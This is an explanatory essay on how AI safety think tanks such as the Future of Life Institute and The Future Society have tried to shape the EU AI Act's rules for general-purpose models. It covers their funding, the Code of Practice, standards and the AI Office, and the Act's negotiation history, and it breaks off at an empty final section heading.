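# How AI safety think tanks try to shape EU AI policy after the AI Act

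## What did the AI Act leave to be decided after its adoption?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, adopted it in 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or medical devices. One short chapter deals with the models underneath products like ChatGPT. A handful of non-profit policy organisations, most with one to a few dozen staff, have tried to shape how the EU writes and applies that chapter. These safety groups are mainly concerned with severe or large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. During the negotiations they focused on the wording of the law. Since 2024 they have turned to a voluntary code, technical standards, the staffing of a Commission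 office and amendments to the Act.

AI safety think tanks had good reason to keep trying to shape the policy after the vote. The chapter states in a few lines what companies must achieve, but leaves to later decisions nearly everything about how they must do it, how much they must do, and who judges whether they have done enough.

### The rules for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The Act places duties on the model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Most providers only have to draw up technical documentation and a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

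Providers of models with "systemic risk" carry more. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Recital 110 of the Act offers examples, among them help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control over a model. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs in front of the articles. They guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.)

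The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure computing work. The second is for the Commission to designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cited an estimate that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk at the time.

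Which companies the strictest rules cover is still partly open. The threshold is a stand-in for capability, and a provider above it can contest the presumption that its model presents systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no such risk despite the computing used. Article 51 also instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary, and the Commission already lists it as "currently under review". Raising it would release some providers from the extra duties. If it stays the same, more efficient training may allow a dangerous model to fall below it.

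Article 55 sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

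The first of these requires a provider to evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but Article 55 names no protocol. It doesn't list the dangers to test for, specify how hard the testers must try, or define a result that would require the provider to hold the model back. It also doesn't settle who does the testing. Recital 114 mentions internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate", without further detail. One company could run a week of tests with its own staff and another could hand its model to outside specialists for two months, and both could claim to have complied with Article 55. The article therefore neither requires nor rules out external assessment (testing of a model, or review of its risk assessment, by people independent of its provider).

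The other duties are no tighter. Cybersecurity must be "adequate". Providers must report incidents "without undue delay", with no number of days attached.

There is a sensible case for writing the law this way, because any test that legislators had named in 2024 would probably have been obsolete within a year or two, and amending an EU regulation takes longer than that. But this approach moved the hard choices from elected politicians to officials, appointed experts and standards committees, who work with much less public attention.

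### Who makes the remaining decisions

The most detailed answer so far is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that sets out one way for providers to meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns systemic risk.

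Codes like this one have "limited legal effect", according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and is usually called the AI Omnibus. They give no presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to treat a company as compliant until they could show otherwise. A provider may cite the Code as its means of compliance, but the Commission may still find that it fell short. A provider that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance.

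The Commission must also decide whether the Code is good enough to rely on. Under the amended Article 56, it publishes its assessment, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives that advises on and coordinates the application of the Act. The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code by formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission can still write binding common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

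Guidelines are quicker, because the Commission writes them itself and needs no vote in Parliament. The July 2025 guidelines cover questions such as when a model counts as general-purpose, for which they use 10^23 FLOP as an indicative marker. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that disagrees with the guidelines can ignore them, but it risks having to defend its reading of the Act in court.

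Harmonised standards rank above both in legal effect. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European associations of national standards organisations, and industry experts do much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard does get the presumption of conformity. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is published, so a group that won a strict clause in the Code could lose it years later in a standards committee. Standards are slow to prepare, and in the Omnibus the European Parliament and Council gave the delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act that covers uses such as hiring.

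The Commission can use delegated acts to change parts of the law itself. It can move the 10^25 threshold, update the criteria for designating models, or alter what the technical documentation must contain. Parliament and the Council cannot rewrite a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, extend that period by another three, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Blocking requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, which in practice gives the Commission's draft the advantage.

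The Act also left enforcement decisions for later. For general-purpose models, only the Commission can make them, acting through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first few cases will probably do more to define "adequate" than any guideline, because they will show how large a fine a particular failure brings. If a company appeals, the Court of Justice makes the final decision.

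National authorities have a smaller role here than in the rest of the Act. They supervise most AI systems, meaning the finished products, while the Commission supervises the models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the model they are built on, with exceptions for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and several other fields. The AI Office therefore generally supervises a chatbot from the model's own developer, while a national authority usually supervises an unrelated firm's product built on the same model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system the Office supervises, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

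These powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. The amended Article 64 provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so these depend on how much Parliament and Council put in the EU budget and how the Commission distributes its posts. Parliament and Council can also reopen the Act whenever the Commission proposes it, as they did after the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025).

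### When the rules take effect

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, adopts the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

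The adoption dates come from European Sources Online. The later dates need checking against the amended text, because the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Parliament and Council did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The duties became law in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone who ignored them, as Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Companies spent that year deciding how seriously to take a Code whose enforcer could not yet impose penalties. As of October 2026, that period has been over for only about two months, which is very little time to judge how the AI Office will use its powers.

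The 2027 deadline has a limited effect because, under Article 111, it covers only models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. Any newer model had to comply from its first day on the EU market. Developers replace their leading models often, so the older ones make up a shrinking part of the problem.

### Access and influence

Every decision described so far has someone who drafts it and someone who can stop it, and an outside group can try to reach either. A group that succeeds has access, meaning contact with decision-makers through, for example, a meeting, a seat in a working group or a contract. It has influence if its action changes a decision in a way that would not have happened otherwise. Access can be traced through meeting registers, participant lists and contract notices, but influence is harder to show because nobody can observe what would have happened if the group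 had not acted.

In a hypothetical case, a safety group meets an AI Office official in March and asks for a rule that outside experts test every model with systemic risk. In July the Commission publishes a document containing such a rule. The group may have caused this, but the rule may already have been in a February draft. Twenty academics and two governments may have asked for the same thing, or the largest companies may already have been paying for outside tests and had no objection. The official may even have agreed to the meeting because she already favoured the idea and wanted arguments for it, in which case her view led to both the meeting and the rule.

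Successive drafts can help show whether a group influenced a text, because they record whether a passage appeared before or after the group asked for it. Unusual wording that matches only one group's submission is stronger evidence than a shared general aim. Testimony from the person who wrote the text is better still, if that person has no reason to overstate or understate the group's influence.

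A count of meetings can also easily miss influence. A drafter may take an idea from a paper by someone she has never met. A group may help to stop a deletion, which leaves no change in the text to show its influence.

A group that depends on grants has reason to present its meetings as results. Its opponents in industry have reason to do the same if they want a rule to look like the work of a small lobby.

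## Which organisations do this work, and who pays for it?

About 700 think tanks appear on the EU's transparency register, the public list where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their aims, staff and money. Roughly a hundred are based in Brussels, according to HCSP (2026), a study from the French government's planning office. Very few work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. The main ones active in Brussels are Pour Demain, The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Centre for Future Generations. Others work on EU rules from national capitals, including SaferAI and CeSIA in Paris and KIRA in Berlin. Being based in a capital is useful because national governments sit on the AI Board and national standards organisations make up CEN and CENELEC.

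Even the first four are only loosely "Brussels groups". The Future Society gave the EU register a Boston address for both its head office and its EU office. FLI is also American, with an address in California. One profile of a Pour Demain staff member, RegHorizon's *David Marti*, calls the group a Swiss think tank, while another, Weblaw's *David Marti*, calls it a European one.

### What each group does

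Pour Demain's early work included a 2023 study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure. Its EU work now centres on general-purpose models and is led by Jimmy Farrell, who previously worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of a European Parliament committee, according to the OECD's *Jimmy Farrell*. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024), a guide for people trying to follow the drafting, is a typical product. Tekla Emborg worked for FLI, which hosts the guide on its website about the Act, so two of the four groups produced it together. Explaining a law takes few resources and can make a small organisation useful to people who may later listen to its recommendations.

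The Future Society has been on the EU register since September 2018. Its entry, as copied in LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), described its mission as "to align AI through better governance". It writes memos for policymakers on subjects such as the AI Office and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision. It also runs a yearly conference, the Athens Roundtable, whose sponsors supply 10 to 12.5% of the organisation's revenue.

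FLI was founded in 2014 and is by far the richest of the four, but most of its spending is unrelated to the EU. It spent $46.2 million worldwide in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. Its EU advocacy cost €446,619 in 2024, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to FLI's own register entry, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). Some of that may have gone to FLI's other European priority, the regulation of autonomous weapons, rather than to AI policy.

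FLI's best-known European product is probably *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, in which Uuk writes every two weeks about developments in the law. FLI's website on the Act serves a similar purpose. FLI lists the site as its own in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Future of Life Institute*, 2026), but the web address contains the law's name, not FLI's, so a casual visitor could miss who runs it.

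The Centre for Future Generations has its office in Brussels and calls itself a "think and do tank". AI is one of its four programmes, alongside neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. Its main AI product in 2025 was a blueprint for a "CERN for AI", a public European research institution modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. The group's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits the blueprint with having "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already floated the idea in 2024, before the group published either of its two reports on it, so the group can at most have helped to keep it on the agenda or make it more specific.

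The Centre for Future Generations got its first money from two foundations, Dreamery and Tanka, and this pays for its basic running costs for five years, according to its *Our funding*. In 2025 it spent about €1.7 million more than it took in and covered the difference from reserves, as planned.

The table gives staff and money for the three groups other than Pour Demain.

| Group | Staff | Money | Main named funders | Source |
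| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society | 4 people on EU work, equal to 2 full-time posts (September 2024) | €1.99 million total budget (2023) | DALHAP Investments, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, FLI (2023) | LobbyFacts |
| Future of Life Institute | 6 people on EU work, equal to 3.25 full-time posts (checked March 2026) | $46.2 million worldwide (2025); €446,619 on EU advocacy (2024) | Lightcone Foundation (2025) | Future of Life Institute; Longterm Wiki |
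| Centre for Future Generations | 35 full-time posts across all programmes (2025) | €7.28 million total spending (2025) | Dreamery Foundation, Tanka Foundation (seed money for the first five years) | Centre for Future Generations |

The staff figures are not directly comparable because The Future Society and FLI declared only the people who work on EU policy, while the Centre for Future Generations counted everyone it employs.

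### Are they "effective altruists"?

Outsiders often place these groups in a camp. Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, did so in early 2025, while independent experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. Her CSIS paper, *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, divided the civil society organisations taking part into three broad groups. "Effective altruists or long-termists" wanted strong safety measures for the most capable models and warned of existential risk. Traditional organisations, such as consumer and human rights groups, cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the shorter term. Rightsholder organisations wanted companies to disclose enough about copyrighted training material for the owners to enforce their rights.

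The label for the first group is Caroli's own. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Longtermism, which is popular in that movement, is the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Caroli named no organisations under the label, so placing any particular organisation there is an inference.

The groups describe themselves in other terms. Uuk introduces FLI as an independent non-profit working to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". Pour Demain works "at the interface between technology and policy", according to its OECD profile. The Centre for Future Generations says it wants to help policymakers "anticipate and govern rapid technological change". Much of its programme concerns products already on sale, such as brain-sensing wearables, although its name sounds longtermist.

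A group might avoid the label because it is a liability in Brussels. Still, Caroli's division conflates how bad a harm would be with how far off it is. A model could help someone make a biological weapon as soon as next year, and people can want testers to check for that before release without holding any view about the distant future. Caroli herself reported that the long-termist organisations wanted mandatory external assessment and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with them. "Safety group" is the more cautious name because it describes what an organisation works on without assuming its philosophy.

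Her division is more useful for showing how allies' aims differed. All three groups wanted stricter and more detailed obligations, but in different parts of the Code. For example, the Code could meet all of a rightsholder organisation's demands on training data without addressing weapons.

### How their means compare with the companies'

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies. That is nearly 80 times what FLI declared for its EU advocacy in 2024, though it covers all technology rules, not just those on AI.

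Companies declare what they spend on EU lobbying, whereas non-commercial organisations declare their total worldwide budget. According to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, a database built on the register, comparing the two figures has been "factually misleading" since the reporting rules changed. FLI's declared EU advocacy, for example, is around 1% of what it spends. It declared about €38.5 million in donations for 2025 in the German Lobbyregister, and comparing that total with SOMO's figure would wrongly suggest that FLI had out-lobbied five of the largest companies in the world.

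Non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, and The Future Society gave none for 2023. A fair total for the safety groups therefore can't be calculated, but a deliberate overestimate can. Everything the Centre for Future Generations and The Future Society spent, including on climate and neurotechnology, plus FLI's spending on EU advocacy, comes to about €9.7 million, using the latest figure in the table for each group. That is less than a third of what the five companies spent on EU lobbying alone. This total excludes Pour Demain and the groups in Paris and Berlin, but they would need about €25 million between them to close the gap.

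The gap is much wider when the rest of the industry is included. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying and run LobbyFacts, found that the digital industry's lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Both organisations have an obvious interest in large numbers, but these are based on the companies' own declarations.

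Such declarations are imprecise, whoever files them. In Germany, FLI named three people who lobby for it directly but declared no spending and no staff time on lobbying in 2025. This may have an innocent explanation, such as a few meetings too short to register, but any single figure is probably best read as an order of magnitude.

Besides lobbyists, the companies fund business groups, consultancies and think tanks. SOMO describes a case from the negotiations on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large platforms. A body called the Connected Commerce Council sent voting recommendations to members of the European Parliament on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses, most did not remember signing. Google had paid for the council's EU work. The council told SOMO that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website. Meanwhile,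 consultancies and think tanks with company funding published estimates of how much the new rules would reduce jobs and growth. To a busy official, these would have looked like several separate sources in agreement. No safety group has the money to do this on the same scale.

Caroli estimates that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered industry in the Code process, where industry made up only about 20% of the participants. This advantage may mean little, because the Code is voluntary and only companies can sign it. Caroli similarly warned that a Code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

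### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Small groups funded by grants depend on their donors. One objection to their work is that this lets a few rich people, some with technology fortunes or ties to effective altruism, decide which AI risks EU policymakers hear about.

Critics usually make the argument about think tanks in general. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* discusses an investigation by journalists at Follow the Money, which found that Google, Microsoft and Meta gave leading Brussels think tanks more than €7 million in 2023. The Good Lobby argues that dependence on large American donors, including philanthropists such as Bill Gates, can undermine a think tank's independence. SOMO makes a more careful version of the argument, about companies. It accepts that a think tank may sincerely believe its own analysis, but holds that companies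 fund it because that analysis will mostly support them. On this view, funders don't need to bribe or instruct think tanks, because they can choose ones whose views already suit them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by several of these companies, called SOMO's reasoning "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It said that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money and that it has criticised its funders. Both claims could be true without refuting SOMO's point, because the think tank might have had fewer staff without the money.

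The safety groups' funding is concentrated. The Lightcone Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $45.2 million in 2025, 99% of its revenue for the year. FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. FLI ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about a month at that year's rate of spending.

Lightcone's money probably comes from one technology fortune. On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as its largest donor "by far", and says that part of his 2021 gift is an endowment. If Lightcone holds that endowment, most of FLI's current income originally came from Buterin. That would fit FLI's remark that it did little fundraising in 2025, but FLI does not confirm the connection in its accounts or on its finances page.

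The Future Society had more donors, though not many. Five contributions made up about 96% of its 2023 budget, and the largest, €750,000 from DALHAP Investments Limited, was more than a third. FLI gave €365,000, or 18%, so when FLI and The Future Society ask the Commission for the same thing, officials should not treat their requests as wholly independent. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation supplied another €377,000. It manages charitable accounts for many separate donors, so the public can't tell from a register entry who chose the grant.

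The ties to effective altruism are easiest to see at the Centre for Future Generations. Its supporters include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to charity and was one of the organisations from which the movement grew. Other supporters include a British public research agency and a climate fund. The seed money came from two other funders. One of them, the Dreamery Foundation, is part of the philanthropy of Steven Schuurman, a Dutch software entrepreneur who co-founded the centre. Dreamery has also backed pro-climate and pro-European political parties, so it does have political aims, but they have little to do with existential risk.

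FLI has answered the objection by saying that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. It also says that it takes no money from governments, Big Tech or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme soon after 2014, but FLI now lists his company SpaceXAI among those whose money it refuses. FLI says that its donors have no say, except for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and past donor, who is one of its five directors and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The Centre for Future Generations says that it accepts no primary funding from governments or corporations and nothing from political parties.

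These rules deal with donors who might tell a group what to say, but not with SOMO's point about selection. Even if Buterin never spoke to anyone at FLI about the AI Act, his gift would still be a large part of why FLI can afford people in Brussels to work on it. The objection is therefore right that funding affects which subjects get attention, but it is a much weaker reason to reject what the groups say about them. Funders' motives also differ. A company that funds work against a rule saves money if the rule fails. It is harder to see what a philanthropist gains from mandatory testing, although one with shares in an AI company could have a financial reason to support or oppose it.

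Rights groups depend on foundations too. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* says that its 17 funders supported 60 organisations that year, more than half of which work on social and environmental justice. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund had raised €10 million over 18 months. With that many funders, losing one would do less harm than losing Lightcone would do to FLI. But the fund still chooses which organisations to support, and this influences what EU policymakers hear about discrimination. Safety donors have a similar influence on what policymakers hear about catastrophic risks.

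More donors won't necessarily make a group more independent. The Centre for Future Generations is replacing its seed money with a wider mix that includes grants for particular programmes, which let the funder pick the subject. Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a grant report that appears to concern the centre's work on AI scenarios, shows how small such a grant can be. About €25,000 covered 85% of an analyst's salary costs for four months, and the project team briefed officials from the Commission and member-state governments on the results.

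## What part did they play while the Act was being negotiated?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council had added some by the time they adopted the Act three years later. Safety groups had asked for such rules, as had many others. The Council wrote the first draft of these rules, for reasons that had little to do with severe risk. The final law left out FLI's most demanding requests, such as compulsory outside checks before release.

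### What organisations wanted before the proposal

Before drafting the law, the Commission published a White Paper with policy options and invited comments from February to June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, used the replies to compare what companies and other organisations wanted. Excluding private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous contributors reduced the 1,216 contributions to 505, about 40% of them from businesses and business associations.

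Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each set of six ratings and estimated a typical score for each kind of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Replies | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
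| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, such as trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted looser rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. But even businesses rated binding requirements as important. Respondents in 2020 largely agreed that AI should be regulated, so no group can take much credit for winning that argument later.

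The study can't show who influenced the Act, because it measures what organisations said they wanted and does not compare this with the law. It also groups safety organisations with privacy campaigners and consumer organisations. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent everyone with an interest in AI. None of the twelve questions was about general-purpose models.

The written comments show that other organisations had already proposed some of the safety groups' later ideas. PICUM, a Brussels organisation that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, wrote that "a trusted external actor" should evaluate whether companies comply. FLI asked for something similar three years later.

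### The Council's drafts of 2021 and 2022

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, which left a gap for systems without one. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* argued that the draft "effectively exempted" developers of such systems from several requirements. FLI was already taking part in the debate in 2021, when Mark Brakel filed its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* with the Commission.

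Slovenia held the Council's rotating presidency that autumn, so it was responsible for drafting compromises between governments. It added general-purpose AI to the text only to exclude it. Releasing such a system would not in itself have triggered any duties under the wording in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). A firm that built the system into a hiring tool, for instance, would have carried the duties.

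After France took over the presidency, it reversed this in May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), applied several requirements for high-risk AI to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. These included risk management, technical documentation and standards of accuracy. Providers would check their own compliance.

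The duties had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, and Article 4c exempted any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it acted in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

The French presidency said it wanted to share responsibilities fairly between companies that make general-purpose systems and those that build on them. This was mainly an argument about which businesses should do the work of compliance, and the presidency's note did not mention weapons or loss of human control. FLI may have encouraged the change, but nothing in the draft suggests the influence of a safety group in particular.

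The Czech presidency then weakened the French version so that the requirements would no longer apply directly. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation, assess the impact and set out how the requirements should apply. It would do this in an implementing act, a binding measure that member states help to control. According to the Council's note of 25 November 2022 on the Commission's proposal, this would allow member states to "keep the final say". Their permanent representatives in Brussels had unanimously backed the text a week earlier, and the Council announced its formal adoption on 6 December 2022.

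The Future of Life Institute's *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022) appeared while the Czech presidency was still redrafting, but it did not prevent a text weaker than the French one. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributes the delay to industry lobbying. Industry did lobby hard, but the fact that the outcome suited companies doesn't prove they caused it, and the Council's own note suggests another motive, that governments wanted to keep control.

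### Parliament's rules for "foundation models"

Parliament went much further than the Council. Its negotiating position of June 2023 passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It created a category of "foundation models", defined as models trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It also placed duties on the providers of these models in the law itself, rather than leaving them to an implementing act. *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, from the legal blog Inside Privacy, called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

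Several lobbies could claim some credit for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Parliament wanted developers to publish a summary of copyrighted training material, and the law firm Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* linked this to rightsholders' concerns. Researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere had also published a brief, with 57 further signatories, against exempting the original developers. *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* summarises the AI Now Institute's case for a broad definition of general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute wanted a broad definition too, so the Act's definition can't be traced to that institute alone.

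### What FLI asked for in July 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began "trilogues", the closed negotiations in which they settle the final text of a law. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) went through both drafts article by article, endorsed the parts they liked and proposed new wording for the rest.

They sided with the Council on the definition, wanting a single broad category of general-purpose systems and objecting to Parliament's separate class of foundation models. They read Parliament's definition as covering GPT-4, because other firms built products on it, but not Anthropic's Claude, which was only available as a stand-alone product. A developer could then avoid the extra duties by temporarily barring European firms from building on its system.

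Brakel and Uuk sided with Parliament on the value chain, the series of companies between the original developer and the final user. They argued that the original developer should carry most of the responsibility because it has the money and knowledge to comply. They also wanted Article 4c removed, and added their own proposal for "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. A developer would have to ask its business customers what they planned to do with the model, check regularly that they were doing it, and restrict access if it found a risk. They noted that Microsoft had already proposed a version of this and that OpenAI favoured such measures.

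Their most ambitious request was for third-party conformity assessment. The Council would have let providers assess themselves, but FLI wanted a notified body (an independent organisation that a government authorises to certify products) to examine each provider's quality management and technical documentation. Accredited auditors would also test for dangerous capabilities and possible use in weapons, and a provider could not release its system without their approval.

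They supported Parliament's plan for an AI Office but wanted it to be an independent EU agency. They warned that without one, the Act could become a "paper tiger".

### The late opposition and the compromise

By autumn the bigger question was whether the law would bind these models at all. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, lobbied for the EU to regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Its founder met the whole German cabinet at a retreat in August 2023. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI.

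The following month the three governments circulated a joint paper that opposed subjecting foundation models to "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

LobbyControl obtained Aleph Alpha papers containing the argument the German government took up, which is better evidence of influence than most accounts of lobbying offer. Germany might have reached the same position anyway, since it had an obvious interest in protecting one of its few AI developers.

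Safety groups also had much less access to policymakers than industry did. In 2023, industry accounted for 66% of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

The Council of the EU (2024) recorded that general-purpose models were among the issues still open after four rounds of trilogues. On 29 November and 1 December, the permanent representatives gave the presidency a revised mandate. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from 6 December, marks changes to an earlier version by the Commission, so the Commission was helping to write the compromise as well as mediating. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial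 intelligence act* (2023).

The deal kept binding duties for all providers and added stricter ones for models with systemic risk. It also introduced codes of practice, which neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed in its original position. The codes apparently came from the three governments' paper. If so, the opponents failed to prevent binding duties but influenced the law more visibly than any safety group did.

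FLI's requests fared as follows. "Refused" means only that the adopted text does not contain the request.

| FLI's request | What the Act did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One broad definition, without separate classes | Covered all general-purpose models, but with a stricter class for systemic risk | Partly met |
| Full duties for all original developers | Required documentation from most, but risk assessment only for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
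| "Know your customer" checks | Contained no such duty | Refused |
| Third-party assessment before release | Required evaluation, but not by an outsider | Refused |
| Removal of the Article 4c exception | Made the duties for models independent of high-risk use | Met |
| Rules in the law itself, not in later acts | Put the duties in the law but left most details for later | Partly met |
| An independent AI Office | Centralised enforcement, but placed the Office inside the Commission | Partly met |

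Every request that FLI won at least in part already had support in Parliament's or the Council's text. The two requests that the negotiators refused went beyond both texts. The negotiators could have reached this result by bargaining between their own positions, without reading FLI's paper. FLI may have helped Parliament keep to its position in November, but comparing the texts can't show whether it did.

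Similar wording doesn't show whether the think tanks influenced the Act, either. Brakel and Uuk wrote of "systemic risks to society as a whole" five months before the deal, and systemic risk became the test for the strictest duties. But the EU's Digital Services Act, which they cited as a model, had already used the idea for large online platforms. There is also another possible explanation for the creation of the AI Office. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency argued in a note to governments that the new rules for models would need "a new more centralised system" of oversight.

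The deal still needed formal approval. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged Parliament and the governments to adopt it quickly, and they did. The group counted industry associations, small businesses and academics among the Act's supporters, so its endorsement probably made little difference.

### Did ChatGPT put these models on the agenda?

Many people credit OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, rather than any advocate, with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The paper *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, for example, traces the debate over specific laws to the "unprecedented popularity" of general-purpose AI systems.

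France proposed duties for general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT's release, so the release can't have prompted the idea. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) places the Council's proposal "just after the launch of ChatGPT". The Council did formally adopt it then, but the permanent representatives had approved the wording twelve days before the launch.

ChatGPT explains what Parliament did next much better than FLI's lobbying does. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory was still complaining that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the issue. By June, Parliament wanted direct duties for developers. FLI had been lobbying on the Act since 2021, so its advocacy alone doesn't explain why Parliament changed its position in those four months.

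The two explanations can both be true. Brakel and Uuk used ChatGPT's rapid growth to argue for urgent rules, and politicians who suddenly need a policy may turn to groups that have one ready.

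## How does AI safety research become a recommendation to the EU?

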